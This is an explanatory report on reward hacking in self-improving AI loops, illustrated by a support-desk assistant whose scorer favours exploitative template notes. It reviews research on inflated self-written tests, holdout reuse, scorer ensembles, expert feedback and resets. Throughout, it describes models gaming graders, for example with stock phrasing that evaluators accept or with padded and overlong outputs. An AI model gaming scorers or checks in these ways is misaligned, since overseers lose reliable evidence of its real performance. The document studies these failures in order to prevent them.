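Two stricter rules for self-written tests didn't solve the problem. One let the model change its tests only by strengthening them, and the other required the program to beat a trivial baseline. Each rule lowered the final Breakout score for four of the six models tested.

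A short theoretical result explains why adding rules may not help. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a check rejects a good edit and $\beta$ the chance that it accepts a harmful one. If the check uses only evidence that the agent can see, then

$$\alpha + \beta \geq 1 - \mathrm{TV},$$

where TV, the *total variation distance*, is the largest difference between the probabilities that good and harmful edits produce the same piece of evidence. Suppose 95% of good edits and 85% of harmful ones pass the agent's tests, and nothing else distinguishes them. TV is then 0.10, so the two error rates add up to at least 90%. Accepting every edit that passes would reject 5% of the good edits and accept 85% of the harmful ones.

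Guo and colleagues propose SEAL, a remedy that adds an outside check to the agent's own tests. The check runs the old and new programs on hidden games and rejects the new one if it scores lower by more than a set tolerance. The agent learns only whether the system accepted its edit. SEAL raised the average Breakout score of all six models. Gemini-3-Flash's score, for example, rose from 7.9 to 30.0.

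The number of proposed edits varied across those runs. In a smaller comparison where it was the same, four models averaged 7.7 with no check, 15.4 with SEAL, and 13.9 with a check that used the agent's own tests and kept the old version if the new one failed. So most of the gain there came from being able to reject an edit at all.

Tests that a model writes for itself also exaggerate progress in business software. In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), models built agents for seven jobs, such as checking supplier invoices and rebooking flights. Each model could question a simulated business user, explore a development copy of the customer's systems, and write its own tests. It kept a new version of the agent only if the score on those tests rose. The researchers then scored the agents on held-out data.

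The comparison covered 24 improvement steps from 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8. On average, the self-grade rose by 16.9 points per build and the held-out score by 3.2. In the 11 steps where both scores changed, they moved in the same direction 10 times, so the self-grade was a fairly good guide to direction. But in 6 of the 24 steps, the self-grade rose and the held-out score did not change. The comparison excluded another 8 builds. Their first self-grades were already close to perfect, so their tests could not guide any improvement.

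The median self-written test set in the study had 7.5 examples. At that size, passing one more test raises the score by about 13 points, so a gain of 16.9 points can come from little more than one extra pass. When Srivastava and colleagues tested three models with and without this self-improvement stage, they found no significant difference in the held-out scores.

### How a held-out set wears out

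A held-out set stops being held out once its results influence what the designers try next. Suppose engineers have marked 500 notes as working and 500 as not working, and the company uses them to compare versions of its scorer. Somebody submits 100 scorers that guess at random, and the company reports each one's accuracy.

On average, the best of the 100 gets about 54% right through luck. Adaptive use of the results does more damage. If a scorer got fewer than half right, the person reverses all of its guesses, and then combines all 100 by majority vote. With $k$ scorers and $n$ notes, the expected accuracy of the vote is approximately

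$$\Phi\!\left(0.8\sqrt{k/n}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Here that is 60%. The combined scorer would still get only 50% right on new notes, because it has learned nothing except which guesses happened to match these 1,000. A standard correction for testing 100 scorers would not cover this one, because it didn't exist until the other results came in.

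The classic remedies limit how much the results reveal about the held-out data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an algorithm called Thresholdout. An analyst asks for an average, such as a scorer's accuracy, and the algorithm computes it on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training result, which reveals very little about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with random noise added, which it can do at most $B$ times.

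The guarantee comes from *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one record can affect the answers. Replacing one held-out record changes the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most $e^{2B/(\sigma n)}$, where $\sigma$ is the noise rate. With $n = 10{,}000$, $\sigma = 0.01$ and $B = 10$, the factor is 1.22. A larger held-out set therefore allows more questions for the same leakage.

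Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) addressed the same problem in machine learning competitions, where teams submit many entries and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Organisers had relied on rules of thumb, such as rounding the scores or limiting how often teams could submit. Their algorithm, also called the Ladder, releases a new score only when an entry improves significantly on the team's previous best. It worked well on real submissions from a Kaggle competition.

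A participant with several accounts weakens this protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that roughly $M/\epsilon^3$ test examples are enough to keep the error within $\epsilon$ when the participant has $M$ accounts. This formula gives ten times as many examples for ten accounts as for one, and eight times as many for half the error. A company whose teams or agents share one held-out set should count all their submissions together.

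### REUSE: accept, reject and nothing else

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, adapt these ideas to systems that repeatedly modify themselves. Their preprint's method, REUSE, works as follows:

1. The designers set aside $n$ tasks that have played no part in development.
2. In each round, a proposer suggests up to $K$ modified systems. The proposer can use development data and the earlier decisions to accept or reject.
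3. REUSE runs each candidate and the current system on the same $n$ tasks.
4. A paired sign test measures the evidence that the candidate is better.
5. If the evidence meets that round's threshold, the candidate replaces the current system, which counts as a *promotion*. If several candidates pass, the one with the largest measured gain replaces it.
6. The proposer learns which candidate won, or that none did. It never sees the scores or the results on individual tasks.

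The sign test ignores tasks on which both systems succeed or both fail. Let $M$ be the number of remaining tasks and $n_+$ the number that only the candidate solves. If the candidate is no better than the current system, it wins each of these tasks with a probability of at most one half. The $p$-value is the chance of at least $n_+$ wins in $M$ fair coin tosses:

$$p = \sum_{i=n_+}^{M} \binom{M}{i} \frac{1}{2^M}.$$

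The threshold comes from an error budget $\alpha$ for the whole run. In round $t$, after $r$ promotions, each comparison gets

$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(r+1)(r+2)\,\binom{t-1}{r}\,K^{r+1}}.$$

Half of $\delta$ goes to the sign test. The other half pays for a lower bound on the size of the improvement.

The first factors in the denominator divide the budget over rounds and possible numbers of promotions. The binomial coefficient and the power of $K$ account for adaptive use. With one candidate per round, two promotions in nine rounds can occur in 36 ways, and each could lead to a different candidate in round 10. Because the proposer sees only decisions, each of those 36 candidates is fixed in advance, independently of the individual held-out tasks. REUSE reserves enough budget to test all of them, although only one is proposed.

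With one candidate per round and $\alpha = 0.05$, the budget in round 1 is $0.05/(2 \times 2) = 0.0125$. In round 10, after two promotions, it is $0.05/(110 \times 12 \times 36)$, or about one in a million. Suppose the support desk uses 200 held-out cases, and the old and new assistants get different results on 40 of them.

| | Round 1, no promotions | Round 10, two promotions |
|---|---|---|
| Error budget | 0.0125 | 0.00000105 |
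| Half used for the sign test | 0.00625 | 0.00000053 |
| Wins needed out of 40 | 29 | 36 |
| True improvement that REUSE can reliably detect | about 10 points | about 17 points |

The budget shrinks by a factor of nearly 12,000, but the improvement needed less than doubles. That improvement is roughly $\sqrt{2d\ln(2/\delta)/n}$, where $\delta$ is the budget and $d$ is the share of tasks on which the systems differ. With $n = 2{,}000$ held-out cases, it would be about 3 points in round 1 and 5 points in round 10.

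With a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, every promotion in the run is a real improvement. This guarantee depends on keeping the held-out set sealed. If an engineer looked up which held-out cases the assistant had failed and changed the training data to fix them, the count of possible histories would no longer include the actual one. The guarantee also applies only to tasks drawn from the same source as the held-out set, so it does not cover success on a new product.

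### What the REUSE experiment found

Sun and colleagues tested the method on one tabular classification problem, predicting from map data whether a patch of forest had a particular type of tree cover. A 7-billion-parameter language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a standard machine learning pipeline, such as a different learning rate. Each run lasted 200 rounds, and they used a separate set of 50,000 examples to check whether each promotion had really helped.

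The table gives totals from 30 runs with a held-out set of 2,000 examples. The rules in the first three rows let the proposer see the held-out scores. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Promotion rule | Promotions | False promotions | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the candidates | 390 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Significance test at 0.05 each time | 193 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Significance test with the error budget divided equally | 38 | 0 | 2.35 |
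| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 |

With 10,000 held-out examples, the best-of-candidates rule still made 71 false promotions, and REUSE again made none. Both ended with a gain of 7.19 points.

REUSE prevented false promotions, but the experiment doesn't show that hiding the scores was the reason. Unlike the other rules, REUSE also screened its candidates on 20,000 development examples and sent only the promising ones to the held-out test. In a follow-up with ten new runs, it used the held-out set only about four times in 200 rounds. An ordinary significance test also removed nearly all the false promotions, even though the proposer saw every score.

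Another follow-up isolated the effect of the final test. With a weaker screen based on 500 development examples, REUSE rejected all nine candidates that brought no improvement. A version without the final test made six false promotions in ten runs.

False promotions did little harm in this experiment. The rule that made 75 of them reached the same final accuracy as REUSE, and later changes could make up for a bad one. A loop that promotes an assistant trained on template notes might not recover so easily, because that assistant writes the next round's data.

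### How much reuse hurts in practice

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often find less overfitting on reused benchmarks than worst-case theory allows, citing a 2019 meta-analysis by Roelofs and colleagues, among others. Their own experiment is consistent with this. The best-of-candidates rule chose among as many as 1,600 candidates using the same 2,000 examples, but those examples overstated its final gain by only 0.43 points. The random-guessing trick described above would produce an overstatement of about 26 points with 1,600 submissions and 2,000 examples.

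The difference probably arises because ordinary proposals aren't designed to extract the answers. Changes to a learning rate produce similar models, and no small set of pipeline settings can encode the labels of 2,000 examples. This is less reassuring when an agent can write arbitrary code and see detailed scores than when a team tries a few sensible changes. In five of the six Breakout comparisons by Guo and colleagues, agents did worse on average when they could see the hidden audit's scores after a rejection. But each average comes from only three runs, and some of the runs varied widely.

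A small audit is still inexact when its scores are hidden. In one run with SEAL, a new program raised the hidden audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the real score fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

Small sets are also the most affected by chance. In *AUTOMEM*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had one language model revise the memory system of another that played three games. The procedure kept a revision only if it scored higher on a fixed list of game seeds, the numbers that determine each game's layout. The final results came from the same seeds. In Crafter, a survival game, the revisions raised progress from 25.0% to 47.3%. The gain is large compared with the standard errors of 5.5 and 2.1 points, and selection over five versions is unlikely to explain all of it.

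A further training stage raised progress in Crafter by another 4.1 points, with smaller gains in the other two games. All three gains are smaller than one standard error if we treat the runs as independent. Wu and colleagues did not measure how much reusing the seeds inflated their results. This would be easy to check by playing the final version on fresh seeds, since these games can generate new worlds on demand.

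### An audit schedule for the support desk

For the support desk, testing a note takes an engineer an hour and reading one takes ten minutes. The company also has 200 sealed cases, each with a confirmed cause, and comparing a diagnosis with that cause takes five minutes.

| When | Check | Engineers' time | Result that stops the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, before training | Read and test 30 random kept notes | 30 hours | Two or more notes with the same exploit |
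| Monthly, before training | Test 60 random rejected notes | 60 hours | Over three months, kept notes work no more often than rejected ones |
| Monthly, before training | Count the domains in all notes | None | A domain has less than half its share of incoming cases, and tests show that its notes are as useful as the rest |
| Monthly, before release | Compare the new and current assistants on the sealed cases | 17 hours | The new assistant loses at least 26 of 40 differing cases |
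| Monthly, after release | Test 40 notes on fresh cases | 40 hours | Over three months, the success rate is at least 10 points below its starting level |
| Quarterly | Read 300 random kept notes | 50 hours | A new kind of exploit that recurs |

The monthly checks take about 147 hours, or nearly one engineer's full-time work. That is a small cost compared with testing all 10,000 notes.

Requiring two exploits before stopping training avoids most false alarms. If exploits are 10% of the kept set and engineers recognise them all, a sample of 30 notes contains at least two 82% of the time. If they are 1%, it does so only 4% of the time. A single exploit is a good reason to read another 30 notes.

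Stopping the loop requires weaker evidence than releasing a new assistant. The loop stops if the new assistant loses at least 26 of 40 differing cases, which would happen about 4% of the time if the old and new assistants were equally good. Releasing the new one under REUSE requires 29 wins in the first round and more in later ones. If the result falls in between, the company keeps the current assistant for another month. The higher bar for release makes sense because a month's delay does little harm, while a bad assistant would write the next 10,000 notes.

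The company should write down these limits before it sees any results, so that nobody changes them after a disappointing month. It should also keep the fresh and sealed cases apart. Engineers can study the fresh cases in detail and later use them as anchor data, because new ones arrive every month. Nobody who works on the assistant should see individual results from the sealed cases. If anyone does, or if the required number of wins becomes unrealistic, the company needs a new sealed set.

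While the company pauses training and finds out what went wrong, customers can keep using the last version of the assistant that passed.

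## Correcting the scorer while the loop runs

When an audit shows that a scorer is rewarding the wrong notes, the company has to correct it. One correction is rarely enough, because the assistant keeps changing in response to what the scorer rewards.

### Why a frozen scorer gets worse

A scorer can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. Take the case where half of the support desk's training mix is anchor data and template notes still spread. Suppose we know every note's true value and check whether the scorer ranks random pairs correctly. It ranks two ordinary notes correctly 75% of the time, but a template note and an ordinary one only 16% of the time, because the template note nearly always scores higher and is usually worse.

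| Month | Template notes in the pool | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 74% |
| 2 | 5% | 69% |
| 3 | 25% | 51% |
| 4 | 50% | 36% |

The figures leave out pairs in which both notes are template notes. If the company kept testing the scorer on pairs from the first month, its accuracy would stay at 74%.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with Atari games in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's score for the agent kept rising while the agent's actual game score fell sharply. Leike and colleagues recommended collecting feedback throughout training, so that users could correct a loophole after the agent found it.

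Training the scorer on more data of the original kind may not correct it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that if a reward model can't represent the true reward exactly, its best fit depends on which items it learns from. For example, a scorer trained on short notes may learn that longer notes are better. Once the assistant's notes become too long, that scorer will rank the longer, worse ones higher, however many short notes it was trained on.

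### Online feedback from an expert

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested repeated correction on two tasks that no program can grade. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment research experiments. A stronger Claude model played the expert, and a model of about the same strength as the writer served as the scorer. The procedure had four steps:

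1. Train the writer by reinforcement learning on the scorer's grades.
2. Stop after a set number of steps, or when the expert's scores begin to fall.
3. Have the expert critique and score a fresh batch of the writer's output.
4. Update the scorer with this feedback and continue training.

They measured agreement through *advantages*. The writer produces several answers to each prompt, and an answer's advantage is its score minus the average score for that prompt. Agreement is the correlation between the expert's advantages and the scorer's, averaged over prompts:

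$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\operatorname{Corr}\left(A_{\text{expert}}, A_{\text{scorer}} \mid x\right)\right].$$

Comparing answers to the same prompt tests the scorer on the differences the writer learns from. A scorer that only recognised which topics lead to good stories would correlate with the expert's raw scores but wouldn't help choose between two stories on the same topic. A clear measurement took roughly a thousand samples.

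The table shows how much of the possible gain each method achieved, where 100% is the gain from training directly on the expert's scores.

| Scorer | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Given revised grading instructions | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| Fine-tuned on expert critiques, smallest amount tested | About 80% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned on expert critiques, largest amount tested | 100% | 100% |

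Agreement rose after an update and then decayed, most clearly for a story scorer that learned only the expert's numerical scores. Each update sharply raised its agreement on the writer's current output, but overoptimisation returned within 200 training steps, and both agreement and the expert's scores fell. A scorer trained on the same number of samples with the full written critiques lasted much longer. In a smaller test, critiques without scores worked as well as critiques with them. This suggests the support desk's engineers should write down why a note failed, because a pass or fail mark contains much less information.

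Positive agreement did not guarantee improvement. In theory it should, at least for small steps. If training raises each answer's probability in proportion to its advantage under the scorer, the expert's average score changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{scorer}}\right],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's score. This is positive whenever the two sets of advantages are positively related. But when the scorer had revised grading instructions, agreement was sometimes positive in later rounds while the expert's scores fell. Ye and Benton also tried a more detailed estimate based on the model's gradients, and it usually predicted gains even during a decline. One possible reason they give is that some failures, such as incoherent or overlong text, set in very suddenly.

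Selecting only the top items causes a related problem. In the support desk's first month, score and value correlate at 0.63 over the whole pool, and would correlate at 0.71 without template notes. Yet the top-scoring 1% of notes are far worse than a random sample, because a strict cut-off keeps mostly template notes and the correlation mostly reflects ordinary ones.

Agreement with the expert was more useful for comparing similar scorers, since those that agreed more at the start usually produced better writers. But this comparison can fail if it uses old output. Ye and Benton restarted training from the original writer with each of the scorers from three successive rounds of fine-tuning. All three agreed with the expert about equally on the original writer's stories. After several hundred steps, the later scorers agreed more, and only the second and third produced the full gain.

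These results are encouraging, but they come from one or two runs per method, and the expert was a language model, which is more consistent than a group of people would be. In the research-plan task, overoptimisation was more sudden, and further updates often didn't raise agreement much.

### Combining several scorers

Another way to correct a scorer's errors is to use an *ensemble*, a group of scorers that rate the same item. If $J$ scorers give an item the scores $r_1, \dots, r_J$, with mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$, the system can select on

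$$\bar r, \qquad \min_j r_j, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \bar r - \lambda s,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for disagreement. In the example below, the support desk has three scorers, uses $\lambda = 1$ and keeps notes that score at least 1.5.

| Note | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough and correct | 2.0, 1.7, 2.3 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 1.76 |
| Correct, about a new product | 3.0, 2.5, 0.0 | 1.83 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
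| Pages of pasted log lines | 9.0, −1.0, −1.0 | 2.33 | −1.00 | −2.38 |
| Template | 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Because of the pasted log lines, one scorer overrates the note so much that it passes on the mean. If that scorer had given it a 5 instead of a 9, the mean would have been 1 and the company would have rejected it. The minimum and the penalised mean both reject it, but they also reject the good note about a new product, because one scorer hadn't learned about that product. All three scorers overrate the template, so it comes first under every rule.

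Taking the minimum score across several reward models also requires their scores to be on a common scale. Each model learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all its scores for that prompt doesn't change its training loss. The minimum could then depend on these arbitrary constants. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fixed this by adding a small training penalty that pulled the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

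### How ensembles have performed

The first systematic test on language models gave very good results. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the 2022 set-up of Gao and colleagues with an ensemble of five small reward models, trained on the same data and differing only in their random seeds. In one version, a quarter of the training labels were wrong, to imitate disagreement between people.

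With best-of-n sampling up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of scorers improved the final gold score over the average single scorer by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selecting on the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimisation, but selecting on the lowest score, or on the mean minus a multiple of the variance, did not. In reinforcement learning, these last two rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single scorer needed a penalty of 0.2, which greatly reduced performance. Four or five scorers were usually enough.

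Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, to compare ensembles whose members shared pretraining with ensembles whose members didn't. In best-of-n sampling of summaries, the outputs chosen by separately pretrained scorers beat those of the unoptimised model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for scorers that shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single scorer. The judge was a larger model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the scorers' errors. Evaluation with a separately trained judge showed more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning.

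They also identified five exploits that no ensemble prevented:

- An assistant trained for helpfulness wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length.
- They also copied passages about twice as long from the original text.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
- They also left out numbers.

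Every member of each ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble's members tend to disagree about borderline cases but can all make the same error on text far from their training data, which is the kind of text optimisation leads to.

Tests from 2026 support this more cautious view. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the reward was the average log-probability that four evaluators gave to "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. The evaluators came from different model families, and one was the model being trained. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the model found stock phrasing that most of the evaluators accepted. With a single evaluator, such phrasing had included "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which is the same sort of claim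 as in the support desk's template notes.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a preprint, analyse how much averaging can achieve. If each scorer's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the error of the mean has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, three scorers reduce the variance by a third, and no number of scorers can reduce it by more than half. In one test, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

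They also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that all the scorers share. For example, the scores at two support desks could match note for note, even though template notes are excellent at the first desk and useless at the second, where every scorer overrates them by the same amount. The means and the disagreements between scorers would be identical, so the company could tell which case it is in only by testing some notes.

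Afrin and Shihab then compared six selection rules on school mathematics problems, with five judges choosing among 32 answers from a very small model. Selecting by the mean of all five judges' scores gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the 120 test problems. The other rules scored between 7.5% and 10.8%, and none was distinguishable from the mean. Using five judges instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). These results are weak evidence that the choice of rule doesn't matter, because the test was small and the model rarely wrote a correct answer. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical case for averaging and derives how fast it brings a proxy closer to the true reward, but averaging removes only errors that differ between scorers.

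Ensembles can take fairly little compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one model three outputs and found that it performed about as well as three full models. The three-output model probably offers less protection than separate models against exploits that work on every scorer, given Eisenstein and colleagues' results on shared pretraining. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes more elaborate designs that route each item to specialised parts of a model, and says they generally slow scoring.

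### Where to spend expert labels

Engineers can label only a small share of the notes, so the company has to decide which notes to label to improve the scorer most. The main ways of choosing notes reveal different errors.

| Notes to label | What the labels can reveal | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scored | Exploits that every scorer rewards, such as the template | Good notes that the scorers reject |
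| Those on which scorers disagree | Errors of one scorer, such as its high score for pasted log lines or its low score for the new product | Errors that all scorers share |
| Random rejected | Kinds of good note that every scorer undervalues, such as the one-line fixes | Exploits that pass the cut-off |

The highest-scored notes are the best place to look for a harmful exploit, but labelling only those wastes time. If engineers labelled the support desk's top 60 notes, 58 would be template notes. A few would be enough to identify the problem, and the engineers could then label random notes from lower in the kept set.

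The evidence so far for labelling the items on which scorers disagree is disappointing. In 2018, Leike and colleagues hoped that uncertainty estimates would help find the most informative items. But Afrin and Shihab report that Gleave and Irving (2022) found no advantage over random labelling for language reward models, and that estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to error. Afrin and Shihab's own pilot study was too small to settle the question.

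Ye and Benton compared random selection with two other ways of choosing a handful of examples for the scorer's instructions. One chose the outputs whose repeated grades from the scorer varied most, and the other chose those on which the scorer and the expert differed most. Neither improved the updated scorer's agreement with the expert. Careful selection might still help with fine-tuning, which they didn't test. Selecting by disagreement with the expert requires the expert to label every candidate first, so it can't reduce the expert's labelling.

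Labelling a random sample is therefore a sensible default, with some labels reserved for the top of the ranking and some for the rejected pile. The support desk already tests 30 random kept notes and 60 random rejected ones in each monthly audit, and it can add them to the scorer's training data after the audit. It then needs new notes to test the updated scorer. The training should also correct for the different rates at which kept and rejected notes are sampled. Each labelled kept note represents about 33 notes in the pool and each labelled rejected note represents 150, so a rejected note should get 4.5 times the weight of a kept one.

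### Retraining the scorer on the kept set alone

Skipping the rejected notes is a shortcut that appeals because the company already has the kept ones and can see how they perform. The worst version treats every kept note as a good example. The old scorer keeps all the template notes and only 9% of the ordinary ones, so a new scorer trained to predict what was kept would learn to favour the template even without any other evidence.

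Using engineers' labels for the kept notes avoids this mistake but leaves others. The ordinary notes in the kept set all have high scores, so they provide little information about how value changes with score. Their scores have a variance of 0.33, compared with 2 in the whole pool, so engineers would have to label about six times as many of them as random ordinary notes to measure the relationship equally precisely.

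The problem gets worse as the loop continues. By the third month in the example with half anchor data, every kept note is a template note. Engineers would correctly mark nearly all of them as bad, but the scorer could not learn from these labels to distinguish good ordinary notes from poor ones. The new scorer might also stop detecting obvious faults, such as blank notes, because no recent training example contains them. Old labels and rejected notes should therefore stay in the scorer's training data.

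### Fixed scorers and moving scorers

If the scorer stays fixed, its scores mean the same thing every month, and engineers can build up a list of its faults. But the assistant can learn to exploit those faults, and the company can't stop this without changing the scorer or the selection rule.

Updating the scorer doesn't help unless the update brings in information from outside the loop. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the model that learned to exploit its own grading was using its current weights to grade itself, which worked about as well as using a frozen copy of the original. The grader changed throughout training, but nothing corrected its criteria for a good answer. Ye and Benton's scorers improved because the expert kept supplying judgements of new output. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also reports faster training and better results on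 a separate test when a reward model was continually adapted to the current answers of the model being trained. This adaptation makes the scorer better suited to new answers, but it can't show that people's preferences differ from what the scorer originally learned.

A moving scorer also makes trends harder to read. If the average score rises after an update, the notes may have improved or the new scorer may be more generous. The support desk can separate the two by following these steps at each update:

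1. Add the latest engineers' labels to all the earlier ones and retrain the scorer.
2. Have engineers label a fresh sample of current notes, and test the old and new scorers on it.
3. Test both scorers on a fixed set of older notes that includes every known exploit and has never been used to train a scorer.
4. Adopt the new scorer if it is better on the current notes and no worse on the older ones.
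5. Use the new scorer to rate last month's notes again, so that both months' averages come from the same scorer.
6. Repeat the test of different cut-offs, because the old cut-off may not suit the new scores.

How often to update the scorer depends on how fast exploits spread. At the support desk, where template notes take over the kept set by the third month, a monthly update could remove them while most of the kept notes are still ordinary. A quarterly update would come after the company had trained the assistant on at least one batch that was half exploits.

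Even a timely correction to the scorer changes only which notes the company keeps afterwards. The assistant has already learned from the earlier notes, and Ye and Benton found that overoptimisation was hard to reverse even with an updated scorer.

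## Resetting the model, the memory and the data

If the assistant has already learned to write template notes, the company can go back to a version from before it did. A *hard reset* returns the model, memory, training pool or scorer to an earlier trusted state and discards what the system has learned since. These four parts feed one another, so an exploit removed from one can come back from the others.

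### What each reset leaves in place

| Part | What resetting it removes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The assistant's habit of writing template notes | Template notes in the memory and training pool, and the scorer that admits them |
| Memory store | Template notes that the assistant could retrieve and copy | The habit, the training pool and the scorer |
| Training pool | Template notes waiting for the next training round | The habit, the memory and the scorer |
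| Scorer | Any faults it has picked up since the earlier version | The habit, the memory and the training pool |

The support desk's scorer has overrated template notes from the start, so restoring an earlier version would not help. The company has to repair the scorer.

This example again uses the loop with half anchor data. The company has run no audits and discovers in month 3 that every kept note is a template note. The assistant has trained on the notes kept in months 1 and 2, and a quarter of the notes it writes now follow the template. In every row below, the company throws away month 3's kept notes without training on them. The percentages are the share of template notes in each later pool.

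| What else the company does | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Restores the original weights and retrains on the notes kept in months 1 and 2 | 15% | 50% | 50% |
| Restores the original weights and discards all kept notes | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| Repairs the scorer | 25% | 0.6% | Under 0.1% |
| Restores the original weights, discards all kept notes and repairs the scorer | 1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

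In the second row, 600 of the 2,000 notes kept from months 1 and 2 (30%) are template notes. They make up 15% of the training mix, so the restored assistant relearns the habit in one training round. Month 4's pool then contains 1,500 template notes, more than enough to fill the kept set. Discarding the old notes as well, as in the third row, only delays the problem, and by month 6 the pool is as bad as it was in month 3.

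The last two rows assume that the repaired scorer gives template notes an average score equal to their true value of −1, with the same random error as for other notes. Template notes then make up only about 1% of the notes it keeps in month 4, even if they are still a quarter of the notes the assistant writes.

If the assistant also retrieves old notes while it works, the company has to clean the assistant's memory too. Of the 3,000 notes kept over the three months, 1,600 are template notes. Even with its weights restored, an assistant that retrieved four of the 3,000 notes at random for each case would retrieve at least one template note 95% of the time.

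The calculation assumes that the assistant copies its latest training mix and forgets everything else. Under that assumption, repairing the scorer seems to make resetting the weights almost unnecessary. If the assistant instead kept half of its old habit through each clean training round, 13% of its notes would still follow the template in month 5.

### Four rounds of correcting the scorer

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how well real models recover once their scorer improves. Each round of their experiment had four steps:

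1. The current model writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A gold model with 7 billion parameters marks the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers train a new scorer on these labels.
4. They train the model against the new scorer for 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with a small KL penalty.

The model had 410 million parameters. The scorers had 70 million, or 160 million in a comparison of sizes. The researchers ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for all but one of the configurations, and tested the model on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps. Every round corrected the scorer, so the researchers could compare ways of handling everything else.

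| Design choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Labels for training the scorer | The latest round's labels, all labels pooled, or an equal sample from each round |
| Scorer to optimise | The latest one, an ensemble of all scorers so far, or one scorer with the average of their weights |
| Starting point for the model | The last round's final model, an interpolation, or the initial fine-tuned model |

The interpolated model starts part of the way between the last round's first and final weights:

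$$\theta_{\text{start, next}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{end}}.$$

Setting $\eta = 1$ means continuing from the last model, and smaller values undo more of the last round's training.

Restarting from the initial fine-tuned model and pooling all the labels was the most robust combination. In the first round, gold scores fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, models that had restarted each time stayed above zero at that distance, however the researchers combined the labels. Pooling gave the highest gold scores, mainly between 50 and 200 nats. With 70-million-parameter scorers, the choice of scorer made little difference, but ensembles of the larger scorers came close to the results of pooling.

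Continuing from the last model worked worst. It overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Restarted models improved in every round with the same way of sampling labels, so better scorers weren't enough for a continued model to recover. With interpolation, the average gold score rose steadily but didn't catch up with restarting, and the most badly overoptimised runs did not recover.

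Gains were small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every option, including restarting. Wolf and colleagues also put the proxy and gold scores on a common scale and compared their full distributions. The distributions moved apart again at high KL in every round, a mismatch that average scores can hide.

These results are a good reason not to rely on the table's fourth row, in which the company repairs the scorer and leaves the weights alone. Ye and Benton's difficulty in reversing overoptimisation with an updated scorer is another reason. But some of the damage in the comparison may come from optimising for longer rather than from a failure to unlearn. A model that continued through all four rounds had 24,000 steps of optimisation, while one that restarted had only 6,000, and the KL penalty kept the continuing model close only to where it started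 its current round.

It is also unclear how far results from such small models apply to large ones. Wolf and colleagues defend the small model by citing Gao and colleagues' 2022 finding that model size hardly changed the shape of the overoptimisation curve. But that finding came from a single round with models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Interpolation also worked much better with the larger scorers, so the disadvantage of not restarting could shrink as scorers improve.

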